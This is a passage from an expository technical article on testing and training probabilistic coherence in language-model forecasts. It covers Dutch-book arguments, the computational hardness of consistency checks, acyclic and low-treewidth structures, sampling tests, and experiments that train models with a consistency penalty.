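Small groups of these clauses nevertheless pass. Suppose that within a group, any s clauses name at least s senators between them. By Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about matching, we can then assign each clause a senator of its own and let that senator vote in the way that makes the clause true. A group can be contradictory only if it contains s clauses crowded onto fewer than s senators. We can bound the expected number of such crowded sets by counting the ways to choose s clauses and s senators, and multiplying by the chance, at most (s/n)³ per clause, that all the clauses fall on those senators.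 The result is at most

$$\left(\frac{e^2 c\, s}{n}\right)^{s}$$

where e is about 2.718. Added up over all sizes s from 2 to n/(2e²c), or about n/(15c), these numbers also shrink towards zero as n grows. (A single clause always names three senators.) With high probability, every group of up to n/(15c) clauses is therefore satisfiable, and the model's certainty about them is coherent.

For a million senators, the two calculations give:

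| Clauses per senator | Guaranteed profit per unit staked is at least | Every group is coherent up to at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.041 | 1,353 clauses |
| 100 | 0.066 | 676 clauses |
| 1,000 | 0.106 | 67 clauses |

The true values may be higher than these bounds. For a fixed number of clauses per senator, the size of the groups that pass grows in proportion to the number of senators. So for any k, a long enough list passes every check on k answers and still loses nearly 1/8 per unit staked. By contrast, in the family where every pair of senators has the same disagreement probability, passing all checks on 100 senators limited the loss to about 0.005.

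Chvátal and Szemerédi (1988) used the sparseness of small groups to prove a stronger result, about programs that infer new clauses from existing ones instead of checking groups. From "X votes yes or Y votes yes" and "X votes no or Z votes yes", such a program can infer "Y votes yes or Z votes yes". This rule is called *resolution*, and applying it repeatedly will eventually expose any contradiction. Chvátal and Szemerédi showed that for random clauses with any fixed c large enough to make the list contradictory, the number of steps in the shortest resolution proof of the contradiction almost certainly grows exponentially with n. The developer would therefore need an impractically long chain of inferences even if every step were correct.

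### How hard are ordinary questions?

NP-completeness describes the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no fast method handles every set of questions, but the sets that developers care about may be much easier. Twenty yes/no events produce about a million worlds, which a linear program can handle directly. For larger sets, *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) describes solvers that build up a short list of useful worlds instead of starting from all of them, as well as some restricted kinds of question that have fast methods.

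Experiments with random clauses show how much the difficulty can vary. Gent and Walsh (1994) report that lists of three-part clauses change from almost always satisfiable to almost always contradictory at about 4.25 clauses per variable, and that hard problems usually cluster around such thresholds. They also found regions where problems were usually easy but occasionally extraordinarily hard. *A Dichotomy Theorem for the Resolution Complexity of Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* notes that solvers take a very long time when the number of clauses is slightly above the threshold. So hard cases can arise without anyone designing them. But random clauses tie each variable to others all over the list, while ordinary questions are more likely to fall into small clusters with few links between them.

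Evidence from ontology alignment, where researchers match terms across the vocabularies of different databases, supports this more hopeful view of detection, but not of repair. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, examined 45 public networks of such matches and found that 23 contained collisions that no check on a pair of vocabularies could reveal. For example, a chain of matches might lead from one term through other vocabularies to a different term in the first vocabulary. Finding these collisions is fast because a program only has to follow the chains, but choosing the smallest set of matches to remove is NP-hard. He and colleagues reach the same conclusion about removing as few claims as possible from a contradictory collection of documents.

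The practical difficulty therefore depends on what the developer wants and how the questions are connected. The hardness proofs rule out a method guaranteed to be fast on everything a user might ask, but they do not show that enforcing consistency on a particular set of forecasting questions is infeasible.

### The bettor's own difficulty

If testing coherence is hard for the developer, finding a Dutch book is hard for the bettor too. Even if he is given the stakes, he has to find his worst-case world to know that his profit is certain. Georgakopoulos and colleagues identify this as the *maximum satisfiability problem*. Each clause has a positive or negative weight, and the task is to find the world where the true clauses have the greatest total weight. The problem is NP-complete even for clauses of two parts. When the bets concern only single claims and pairs, the worst world corresponds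 to the lowest-energy state of the Ising model, a standard physical model of magnets. Pitowsky credits Francisco Barahona with proving that finding this state is hard.

A fast way to find the bettor's worst world would also give the developer a fast test of coherence. The bettor could propose some stakes and find his worst world under them. If he profited even there, he would have his Dutch book. If not, that world would rule out those stakes and many others, and he could use it to choose better ones. Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that a method of this kind determines whether m answers are coherent within about m² log m rounds.

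How much this protects the model depends on its prices. If it gives probability 1 to every clause on a list, the bettor can sell it a ticket on each one without risk, since he collects 1 per ticket and never pays out more, though he may not know whether he will profit. In the map example, the model prices each colour at one third, so a bettor who wrongly believes that the map has no valid colouring could lose money.

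A bettor who also chooses the questions is in a much better position. He can hide a contradiction he already knows in a long list of claims. He can also draw a long list of random clauses. He knows from the calculation above that nearly every such list gives him a profit of close to 1/8, so he doesn't need to examine the one he drew.

A bettor can exploit the model even more simply with arithmetic. He multiplies two secret primes, each several hundred digits long, and asks the model for the last digit of the smaller one. The model cannot factor the product, so it assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of 1, 3, 7 and 9. These probabilities sum to 1 and look reasonable, but the laws of arithmetic hold in every possible world, so only one of the four answers is logically possible. The bettor knows which one, so he buys a ticket on it for 0.25 that pays 1, for a guaranteed profit of 0.75.

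The model's answers are incoherent by the strict definition, and it would have to factor the number to avoid the loss. The definition requires a coherent agent to be certain of every logical consequence of what it knows, however long the calculation takes, a demand philosophers call *logical omniscience*. A probability of 0.25 hardly seems like a mistake here, since no known method would let an ordinary computer do better.

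### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposed a standard for agents that cannot work out every logical consequence at once. Each day, an agent sets prices for tickets on logical and mathematical claims, while a separate process gradually proves more of the claims. The traders who bet against the agent are programs that must compute their trades in polynomial time. The agent meets the standard if no such trader can make an unlimited profit over time while risking only a limited amount.

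The standard allows a trader to win some money, but it forbids any pattern in the agent's prices that a fast program could exploit forever. If the prices for a claim and its negation kept summing to 1.1, a trader could profit forever by selling both tickets every day, so the prices must eventually stop summing to 1.1. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an agent meeting the standard becomes coherent in the limit, although its prices may be incoherent on any given day. They also gave an algorithm that meets the standard, but it is far too slow for practical use.

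Dragonevskiy credits this work as a forerunner of his ladder, but the two limit the bettor differently. On the ladder, a bettor can use only k propositions at a time, even when a larger book would be easy to find. Logical induction limits computing time instead. A trader can buy tickets on all ten candidates priced at 0.09, or sell tickets on every claim in a contradictory ring of a thousand, because a fast program can work out those bets. Limiting time instead of group size therefore exposes the incoherence in the candidates, the rooms and the rings that small checks missed. Incoherence that no fast program can find may still last for a long time.

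The guarantee also relies on prices continuing to respond to the traders. A language model with fixed weights does not change its answers after a losing bet, so a bettor who finds one Dutch book against it can use the same book again.

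## Structures in which local checks are enough

The hardness results apply to arbitrary sets of questions, and some sets are much easier. The three senators' tables have no common distribution, for example, but any two of them do. Suppose a model has answered only about X and Y and about Y and Z, again giving each pair a probability of 0.8 of voting differently. Writing x, y and z for the three votes, we can join the two tables with

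$$P(x,y,z) = P(x,y)\,P(z \mid y)$$

Summing over z gives back the first table. Summing over x gives back the second, because both tables give Y the same probability of voting yes. A developer can therefore show that the answers are coherent just by comparing the two tables on Y, the senator they share.

In the joined distribution, X and Z vote differently with probability 0.32. Other distributions that fit the two tables can give any value from 0 to 0.4. Atserias and Kolaitis cite a proof that the joined distribution has the highest entropy of all that fit, so it adds no dependence between X and Z beyond what the tables require. The original model's answer of 0.8 for X and Z is outside this range, which is why the third table made its answers incoherent.

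### Overlaps that form a tree

A table for Z and a fourth senator, W, can join the first two in the same way, since it shares only Z with them. In general, we can join tables one at a time if we can order them so that each new table's overlap with all the earlier ones lies inside a single earlier table. The triangle of senators has no such order, because whichever table comes last shares two senators with the earlier tables, and neither earlier table contains both.

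A pattern of groups that has such an order is called *acyclic*. Equivalently, the groups can be arranged as a tree so that the groups containing any given variable form a connected part of it. To test for this, we repeatedly delete any variable that appears in only one group and any group contained in another. The pattern is acyclic exactly when this removes everything. In the triangle, nothing can be deleted, because every senator appears in two groups and no group contains another.

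Vorob'ev proved in 1962 that agreement on overlaps guarantees a common distribution exactly when the pattern of overlaps is acyclic. Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis proved the corresponding result for database tables in 1983, apparently without knowing of his work. Atserias and Kolaitis showed that the conditions in the two results are equivalent, and proved a general theorem that includes both.

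The "exactly" means that every cyclic pattern allows a failure, even if the tables are larger than pairs. Take four dials, each set to 0, 1 or 2, and a model that gives a probability table for every group of three. Three of the tables give equal probability to the nine combinations whose sum is a multiple of 3, and no probability to the rest. The fourth does the same for the nine combinations whose sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Any two tables share two dials, and both give each of the nine settings of those dials a probability of 1/9, so all the tables agree. But the four conditions cannot all hold, because adding the four sums counts each dial three times and must give a multiple of 3, while the four remainders add up to 1. A bettor who sells the model a ticket on each condition, priced at its probability of 1, makes at least 0.25 per unit staked. This is an instance of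 a construction that Atserias and Kolaitis use to prove that direction of the theorem.

The other direction depends on the arithmetic of probabilities. In *Consistency of Relations over Monoids*, Atserias and Kolaitis (2023) consider tables that record only whether each row appears zero times, once, or at least twice. Three such tables in a chain can be pairwise consistent even when no single table is consistent with all three.

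The theorem also assumes that the model has given a complete, coherent table for every group. *Directed Cycles in Belief Networks* (Wen, 2013) gives an example in which checking part of a table is not enough. A model gives A a probability of 0.7 if B is true and 0.2 if B is false, and gives B a probability of 0.8 if A is true and 0.1 if A is false. Any three of these answers fit some table, but no table fits all four. In any table, changing B from false to true multiplies the odds of A by the same factor as changing A from false to true multiplies the odds of B. The first two answers imply a factor of about 9, while the last two imply a factor of 36.

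### Treewidth

Using larger groups can make a cyclic pattern acyclic. Suppose 100 senators form a ring and the model has given a table for each pair of neighbours. Grouping senator 1 with each pair of neighbours among the other 99 gives 98 groups of three. These groups form an acyclic pattern, and every pair of neighbours on the ring lies inside one of them. The developer can then use a linear program to search for a table for each group that matches the model's answers and agrees with the other tables. By the theorem, such tables exist exactly when the answers are coherent. The program has 98 × 8 = 784 unknowns, compared with the 1.3 × 10³⁰ worlds for 100 senators, and the developer does not have to ask the model anything more.

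The *treewidth* of a network is the smallest possible size of its largest group, minus one. A tree has treewidth 1, a ring 2, and a 10-by-10 grid 10. If every pair of 100 senators is linked, the treewidth is 99, because one group must contain all of them.

According to Heng, an exact check takes roughly n·dʷ⁺¹ steps, where n is the number of variables, d is the number of values each can take, and w is the treewidth. For yes/no questions, that is about 800 steps for the ring and 200,000 for the grid. The number of questions therefore matters much less than how densely they are connected.

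Wen applied this method to a survey of life in mining towns. In the survey, powerlessness and mental problems affect each other, alienation at work also affects powerlessness, and bad living conditions also affect mental problems. Despite the loop, the variables can be divided into two groups that form a tree. Both groups contain powerlessness and mental problems, and one adds alienation while the other adds living conditions. A program can check each group separately and then compare them on the two variables they share. For larger networks, Wen notes that finding the best way to add links is NP-hard, and he uses a search method that finds a good way instead.

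### Separate blocks

The simplest acyclic pattern has no overlaps. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) studies systems in which several language models each answer some of the questions and a program collects their answers. It proves that coherence within each model's answers guarantees coherence overall exactly when no constraint links the answers of different models. For example, if one model gives the Republican candidate a probability of 0.6 and another gives the Democrat 0.6, each model is coherent on its own, but the combined answers are incoherent because the probabilities sum to 1.2.

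If no constraint links the blocks, any coherent answers for one block can be combined with any coherent answers for another. If a constraint does link them, it rules out some combination of answers that are coherent within each block, and the models could give that combination. Two models that answer the same question are also linked, because their answers must be equal.

We can make each separate block coherent on its own, so a bettor who combines bets from different blocks can't guarantee more profit per unit staked than by betting on the single most profitable block. If no block has more than five answers, checking every group of five finds the bettor's highest guaranteed profit per unit staked.

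A link here means a logical constraint, so correlated events need not be linked. Ice cream sales and drownings both rise in hot weather, but any two probabilities for "ice cream sales will rise" and "drownings will rise" are coherent. Asking whether both will rise links the two, because the probabilities of the two events limit the probability that both happen. Whether a model's beliefs fall into separate blocks therefore depends on what people ask it.

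### Exact exchange rates

With exchange rates, a small set of loops can settle all the others. Suppose a model has quoted m rates among n goods, and the quotes connect all the goods. Choose n − 1 quotes that connect every good without forming a loop, which is called a *spanning tree*. If we fix the value of one good at 1, these quotes determine the values of all the others. Each remaining quote closes one loop with the tree, and the loop breaks even exactly when the quote matches the values. There are

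$$m - n + 1$$

of these loops. If they all break even, every quote is a ratio of two values, so every other round trip breaks even as well.

The developer needs 4,851 checks to cover all 4,950 rates among 100 goods, although there are more than 10¹⁵⁵ possible round trips. The earlier example, with six options and one extra comparison between A and C, needs two checks. Training on the triangle A, B, C covered one and left a cycle worth 14 cents per round. A penalty on the ring A, C, D, E, F would have covered the other.

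Such a set of loops is called a *cycle basis*. *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (2022) proves that checking the cycles in one basis is also enough to show that certain data on choices are consistent. The spanning-tree version also appears in robotics, where *Sparse Pose Graph Optimization in Cycle Space* (2022) compares ways of choosing the basis. Heng's example converts between units. One program converts metres to millimetres, a second converts millimetres to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4, and a third converts inches back to metres. One metre comes back as 1.016 metres, so a single check on the loop finds the error.

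These checks also work when the quotes are slightly off. If each of the 4,851 quotes outside the tree is within 0.5% of the rate the tree implies, the tree's values are a coherent set of prices within 0.5% of every quote. If the violations are small, then, the answers must be close to coherent, which was not true for the chain of paraphrases. The small errors can still add up over a long round trip of trades.

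None of these checks is necessary if the model stores a single value for each item, since scores on one scale cannot form a cycle. *All Graphs Lead to Rome* (2019) uses this idea to match features across photographs. Checking every triple of n images involves on the order of n³ conditions, but matching each image to a shared list of features reduces this to the order of n².

### Training networks of maps

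Researchers in computer vision use similar sets of checks as a training signal. *Path-Invariant Map Networks* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2018) trains several neural networks together, each of which converts one kind of data into another. These networks may not have inverses, so there may be no way to go around a loop. For example, if networks convert a to b, b to c, and a to c, no route returns to its start, but two routes lead from a to c. The method therefore requires all routes between the same two points to give the same result.

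The number of pairs of routes can be enormous, but if a small selection of pairs agrees, the rest must agree too. If no route returns to its start, the selection needs at most the number of data types times the number of networks. For other arrangements, there is a method whose selection is also of this order. Finding the smallest selection is conjectured to be NP-hard. Short routes are preferable because comparing long ones gives each network along the way only a weak training signal.

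Zhang and colleagues trained networks to label objects in indoor 3D scenes, using six representations of the scenes. When they also trained for agreement between routes on unlabelled scenes, they needed labels for 8% of the data to match a single network trained with 30% to 100% of the labels. A selected set of checks can therefore improve accuracy, but the guarantee about the remaining routes applies only when the selected ones agree exactly, which training rarely achieves.

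Guibas, Huang and Liang (2019) later chose and weighted the cycles to make the joint training problem easier to optimise. The same solutions can satisfy two sets of checks exactly, but training may approach those solutions faster with one set than with the other.

### When random checks are enough

A random sample of checks normally bounds only the average violation. For some families of questions, however, a low failure rate also implies that most of the answers are jointly consistent.

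Suppose 40 senators have voted, and a model answers yes or no to "Did an odd number of these senators vote yes?" for each of the roughly 1.1 × 10¹² possible sets of senators. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's *linearity test* picks two sets at random and forms a third from the senators who belong to exactly one of them. If the first two answers match, the third must be no; otherwise it must be yes. Later work proved that if a share ε of all possible tests fail, some single list of votes agrees with at least 1 − ε of the model's answers. If 1,000 random tests all pass, the developer can be 95% confident that a single list of votes fits at least 99.7% of the answers.

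The contradictory rings of claims also concerned whether votes were equal or different, and small checks could not detect them. Here the model has answered about every set, so a contradiction can't go undetected in a long chain of sparse claims. The remaining 0.3% can still contain contradictions. A bettor who finds one failing test can sell the model tickets on its three answers and be sure of a profit of a third of his stake.

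The developer can also repair these answers. To correct the answer about a particular set, the developer picks a second set at random, asks the model about the second set and about the set of senators who are in exactly one of the two, and combines the two answers. Each question, taken alone, is about a random set, so both answers fit the common world at least 99.4% of the time, even if the model's direct answer about the original set does not.

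For preferences, Fox and Sudakov (2008), in *Unavoidable patterns*, prove a similar result. If a model has compared every pair of n options without ties, and t triples are cycles, we can make its preferences fit a ranking by reversing at most

$$27\sqrt{nt}$$

of them. The proof works like a sorting method. It picks an option that lies in few cycles, puts the options preferred to it above and the rest below, and repeats this within each part. Every preference that goes against the split forms a three-option cycle with the chosen option, so a small number of cycles means few reversals.

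If a million random triples from 100,000 options contain no cycle, Fox and Sudakov's bound lets the developer be 95% confident that some ranking fits at least 96% of the model's 5 billion comparisons. The bound does not rule out a single reversed preference, and it requires a comparison for every pair. For patterns other than three-option cycles, the usual proof gives much weaker guarantees. *The Removal Lemma for Tournaments* (2017) describes that proof's bounds as tower-type, meaning they involve stacks of repeated powers, so the proof would require a sample too large to collect.

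### Which pairs to compare

When the developer cannot check every pair, the choice of pairs matters. Suppose a model answers 1,000 paraphrases of one question. If the developer arranges them in a ring and compares only neighbours, the answers can climb from 0 to 1 and back in steps of 0.002. If the developer instead compares each paraphrase with ten others chosen at random, the checks form an *expander*, a network that cannot be divided into two large parts without cutting many links. For networks where each item has the same number of links,

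$$\text{variance of the answers} \le \frac{\text{average squared gap between linked answers}}{2\gamma}$$

where γ, the *spectral gap*, is a number that measures how well connected the network is. It is about 0.4 for the random network and 0.00002 for the ring. If the average squared gap is 0.001, the answers in the random network typically lie within about 0.035 of their mean. For the ring, the bound is 25, which is useless because the variance of probabilities is never more than 0.25. The random network takes 5,000 checks and the ring 1,000, but there are 499,500 possible pairs. A few paraphrases can still be far from the rest, since the bound concerns the average.

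*Agreement testing* extends this idea from single answers to groups. Each group of variables has its own list of values, and the test checks whether two random overlapping groups agree on the variables they share. Dinur and Kaufman (2017) proved that when the groups come from a suitable high-dimensional expander, a low failure rate implies that one global list of values matches most of the groups.

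This theorem applies to definite values but not to probability tables, as the example of the three senators shows. Heng similarly notes that a team of AI agents can miss a contradiction around a loop if they compare only what each considers possible, but would find it if they compared the values to which each has committed.

### Rules that propagation can decide

If a model is certain of every claim on a list, coherence means that all the claims can be true together. A program can look for contradictions by *propagation*. For each pair of variables, it tracks which combinations of values are still possible. It deletes a combination if some third variable has no value that fits with it, and repeats this until nothing changes. If a pair has no combinations left, the claims are contradictory.

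Propagation finds the contradictory rings that checks on small groups of answers miss. From "V equals W" and "W equals X", the program derives "V equals X", and it continues around the ring until it reaches a contradiction. Each step involves only three variables, but the program records relations that are not among the model's answers. A consistency check that only scores the model's answers does not derive these relations.

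For some kinds of claim, propagation can stop without finding a contradiction even though one exists. Barto and Kozik proved that some fixed level of propagation decides every list of claims exactly when the permitted kinds of claim cannot express equations such as x + y + z = 1 in modular arithmetic. "An odd number of X, Y and Z voted yes" is an equation of this kind, so no fixed level is enough for such claims, although ordinary algebra solves them quickly. Clauses with three parts can express the same equations, so no fixed level works for them either. Propagation always decides clauses with two parts, which cannot express these equations. It also decides rules with any number of conditions and one conclusion, such as "if an animal has feathers and lays eggs, it is a bird".

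This result holds only when the clauses are certain. The map-colouring proof showed that with other probabilities, coherence is hard to test even for clauses with two parts. Propagation can therefore check a model's definitions and classifications, but not its forecasts.

### An election forecast

Ordinary forecasting questions can sometimes be arranged to meet one of these conditions. Suppose a model forecasts a US presidential election between two candidates, with 51 separate contests for the states and Washington, D.C., all treated as winner-take-all for simplicity. The model divides the possible national swing into ten bands and, for each contest, gives a table of joint probabilities for the swing band and the winner. These tables overlap only on the swing, so they form a tree. If they all give the same probabilities for the swing, the model's answers are coherent. Heng recommends the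 same arrangement for teams of agents, in which one central agent holds everything the others share.

Now a user asks for the probability that the first candidate will win at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes. The answer depends on every contest, and there are 10 × 2⁵¹, or about 2 × 10¹⁶, combinations of swing and results. But a program can count the votes one contest at a time. Each group then contains the swing, the running total before and after a contest, and that contest's result, with at most 10 × 539 × 2 = 10,780 possible combinations. The 51 groups form a chain with about 550,000 unknowns, which a linear program can handle. This works because the earlier results affect the final count only through the running total.

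Other questions have no such summary. If the user asks whether each pair of states will vote the same way, every contest is linked to every other, and the treewidth is at least 50. Questions about the economy, the candidates' health or a war abroad add further links. Loops seem to be common even in curated data. Pairwise checks reveal every collision when vocabularies are connected in a tree, so the 23 of Heng's vocabulary networks with hidden collisions must all have contained loops.

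The other conditions fit particular kinds of belief. Lengths, prices and dates each have a single scale, so checks on a cycle basis can cover a model's comparisons within each. Sampling works for large, regular families of questions, such as all comparisons among a list of options, where it limits the share of bad answers but not how bad the worst one can be. A general-purpose model also has to answer questions that link these families, and a developer cannot predict which links users will create.

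## What happens when language models are trained on some checks and tested on others

Researchers can test whether training on small checks teaches a model a general method for staying coherent by training it on some checks and scoring it on others. The earliest work on this question corrected a model's answers without changing its weights and showed that enforcing one rule can make the answers violate others.

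### Correcting answers one rule at a time

In 2024, Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that uses GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI. To answer a question about A under the negation rule, the program also asks the model about "not A". It then finds the coherent pair of probabilities that a bettor would use to exploit the two answers, and returns the one for A. This corrected probability is the average of the model's answer for A and 1 minus its answer for "not A". The average is taken in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. A further round applies the same correction to the previous round's answers.

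One round with all ten rules takes 49 model calls per question. Four rounds would take 49⁴, or about 5.8 million calls, which Paleka and colleagues priced at roughly $2,500 per question. They therefore corrected for only one or two rules at a time, but tested the corrected answers on all ten. The table gives the average violation of each rule on questions from news articles. Violations are measured with their logarithmic score, on which 0.01 counts as a failure. The last two columns show the violations after four corrections with the negation rule and after four with the evidence rule, respectively.

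| Rule | Condition | Uncorrected | Negation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| And | max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Or | max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)) | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
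| And with or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.035 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.040 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.044 |
| Evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
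| Average of all ten | | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.173 |

Correcting the forecasts for negation nearly eliminated violations of the negation rule and reduced violations of paraphrase and consequence, the other two rules that link only two answers. But violations got worse for five of the seven rules that link three or four answers. The average violation rose by half, and the forecasts became less accurate.

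Suppose, for example, that a model gives 0.3 to A and 0.7 to "not A", which is coherent, but gives 0.2 to "A and B" and only 0.5 to its negation. Correcting the second pair raises "A and B" to about 0.33 but leaves A at 0.3. The model now gives "A and B" a higher probability than A, which is an incoherence it didn't have before the correction.

The evidence rule did better. Each correction with this rule adjusts the forecast for A to fit the answers to questions about a new event B. Four corrections lowered the average violation of all ten rules and improved the Brier score. But the share of failed negation checks rose from 43% to 53%, because more violations were small but above the threshold. Correcting for paraphrase improved the Brier score to 0.175, while correcting for negation and paraphrase together worsened it to 0.202. Paleka and colleagues concluded that correcting for one rule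 does not reliably improve accuracy or consistency with other rules.

They had also found that more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Across the models they tested, violations of the conditional rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. The corrections show that this does not mean that consistency causes accuracy, since better models may be better at both.

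ArbitrageForecaster could not have learned a general method, because the model inside it never changed. A model whose weights change in training might.

### Training on pairs

Dragonevskiy trained models against bets on pairs of answers. Some bets covered a claim and its negation, and the rest covered the same claim in two formats, a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English.

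He included the second kind because ordinary training can make a model's answers depend on the format. Suppose half the writers in a training corpus assert a claim and half deny it. Of those who assert it, 60% write in Russian and 40% in English, and the shares are reversed for those who deny it. A Russian text then has a 60% chance of coming from someone who asserts the claim. A model that predicts the corpus perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.6 in Russian and 0.4 in English, so a bettor can buy at 0.4, sell at 0.6, and make 0.1 per unit staked. More data or a larger model would not help, because training on the corpus rewards these answers. The language of a user's question is no evidence about the claim, even though the language of a text is evidence about its writer.

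The first experiment trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters in two groups of four runs. The control group trained only on facts, and the second group trained on the same facts with the bettor's profit added to the loss at full weight. Runs within a group differed only in their random starting point. The penalty cut the median profit on new negation pairs from 0.237 to 0.003. This means the two probabilities in a typical pair went from missing a sum of 1 by 0.47 to missing it by less than 0.01.

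But two of the four penalised runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Average accuracy was 79% on new facts, against 86% for the control group, and 70% on questions that required a chain of inferences, against 95%. The collapse was avoidable, since another run had a negation profit of 0.006 and was 86% accurate on facts and 98% accurate on chains.

For the follow-up, Dragonevskiy cut the weight of the penalty to 0.3 and added a Brier score for claims in the checks whose truth he knew. Every 200 steps, he scored the model on a separate set of facts and checks, and he kept the version with the best combined score. The control group went through the same selection. These are the averages over ten runs per group:

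| Measure | Untrained | Facts only | Facts, penalty and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on negation pairs (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit across formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Profit on transitivity triples (mean) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |
| Accuracy on inference chains | 73% | 94% | 91% |

The improvement on negation and across formats did not reduce accuracy on new facts. Two of the ten runs missed the stability target. One had a real drop in accuracy, and the other missed the target by one percentage point on inference chains.

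The Brier score explains part of the gain on negation. It pulls the answer for a true claim towards 1 and the answer for its negation towards 0, so it indirectly enforces the negation rule. When Dragonevskiy trained with the Brier score but no penalty, the negation profit fell to 0.118. Adding the penalty reduced it further, to 0.0015. Across formats, the Brier score alone brought no improvement, so the whole gain came from the penalty.

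### From pairs to triples

Dragonevskiy had predicted from his ladder of bettors that training on pairs would carry over to new pairs but not to triples. He tested this with two kinds of triple that were never scored during training. The three questions in a transitivity triple are whether A is higher than B, whether B is higher than C, and whether A is higher than C. The three in a conjunction triple are whether one claim is true, whether a second claim is true, and whether both are true.

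The transitivity results contradicted the prediction. The improvement from training on pairs carried over to transitivity in all ten runs of the follow-up, and a bettor's average profit against the trained model was 0.0015, lower than against the untrained model or the control group. Better knowledge of the facts cannot explain this, because the control group was almost as accurate and a bettor could make 13 times as much against it. Dragonevskiy suggests that training on pairs improves how the model uses particular words, such as "higher", and that this carries over to other questions containing them.

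The effect was small in absolute terms. The largest possible profit on a transitivity triple is one third, which occurs when a model is certain that both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The untrained model already allowed a profit of about 1% of that. Most of the difference between the two groups arose because training on facts alone made transitivity worse, and the penalty prevented this.

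Dragonevskiy reports that the penalty made no difference to conjunction beyond noise, as he had predicted. That is true relative to the untrained model, since the profit was 0.070 before training and 0.069 after training with the penalty. But in the control group it rose to 0.118, and the gap between the groups is almost twice the spread among the penalised runs (0.026). By the standard he applied to transitivity in the same experiment, training on pairs helped with conjunction too, by preventing damage that training on facts would otherwise have done. Neither reading is secure, because he gives conjunction results only for the first experiment, which had four runs per group, and two of the penalised runs collapsed.

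Both results are compatible with the mathematics, which allows training on pairs to improve consistency on triples in practice. The tests involve at most three answers, so they provide little evidence about larger groups. The transitivity triples are the closest these experiments come to testing for preference cycles, but they concern facts that a model can recall, such as the heights of mountains, and a model has no such record to draw on when it states its preferences.

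### A bettor that learns

Dragonevskiy wrote the bets himself in the earlier experiments. He then used a small neural network to find profitable bets instead. The network divided a budget among eight pairs of answers. Four had a real logical link, and four were decoys, such as a claim paired with the negation of an unrelated claim. No bet on a decoy can guarantee a profit. The network received the language model's probabilities and surface features, such as whether a sentence contained a negation or how many words the two sentences shared, but no labels showing which pairs were logically linked.

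The network put about half its budget on real pairs at the start and 75% by the end. The model trained against it did about as well on the checks as models trained against the hand-written bets. The negation profit was 0.000 to three decimals, and the profit across formats was 0.041. Accuracy was 84% on new facts but averaged only 74% on inference chains, where it varied a lot between runs.

This is a small version of the adversary that Paleka and colleagues proposed. It shows that a network can learn to recognise real links between sentences, which would matter for unlabelled text. But the network could only choose among pairs, so it could not have found the Dutch books that pairwise training misses.

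### Other models and other wordings

The recipe only partly worked on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The negation profit fell from 0.118 to 0.000, but the experiment failed three of the criteria that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. The profit across formats fell by a factor of 1.9 instead of the required 2, the penalised group was less accurate than the control group, and too few runs were stable. One of the four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts. Four later runs, with either a smaller penalty or a larger weight on the Brier score, avoided the collapse. This suggests that the weights need adjusting for each model size, but two runs per setting are too few to show how reliable the adjustment is.

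Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from another family, gave results similar to those of the smaller Qwen model. Its median negation profit fell from 0.086 to zero (to four decimal places), and its accuracy on facts was 82%, against 78% for the control group. However, its mean profit fell only from 0.221 to 0.076. Since the profit on a single pair cannot exceed 0.5, at least 15% of the pairs were still incoherent. The training fixed the typical pair but left large errors in a minority of pairs, and a bettor would pick those.

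Dragonevskiy also tested whether the model had learned negation or only one phrase for it. During training, the negated claims began with the Russian for "it is not the case that". When he tested Phi-3.5-mini on claims that began with "it is false that", the median profit was 0.0052, hundreds of times higher than with the familiar phrase but far below the control group's 0.126. Most of what the model had learned applied to the new wording.

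All this evidence comes from a single-author preprint on small models that has not been peer reviewed. Dragonevskiy wrote down his criteria before each experiment but kept them in his own files instead of depositing them with a registry. His test questions are new but use the same templates as the training questions, apart from the one new phrase for negation. We don't know how the trained models would behave on questions in ordinary prose.

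### Learning a rule from examples

A model can also learn a rule from many facts that obey it, without being penalized for breaking it. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) studied when this happens by building artificial worlds of 1,024 states, with actions that lead from one state to another. In one world, "left" and "right" undo each other, so if "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, "right" must lead from 1 to 2. They trained small networks on 95% of the steps and tested them on the other 5%, all of which followed from the training steps and the rule. A wrong answer on the test therefore contradicts what the model has already learned.

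The result depended on the format of the training data. When the data showed every state along a two-step path, the network learned the training steps perfectly but did no better than chance on the test steps. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training made no difference. When the data left out the middle state of the same paths, so that the network had to combine the two steps itself, accuracy on the test steps averaged 96%. This held for rules about actions that undo each other, actions whose order does not matter, and pairs of actions that have the same effect as a third.

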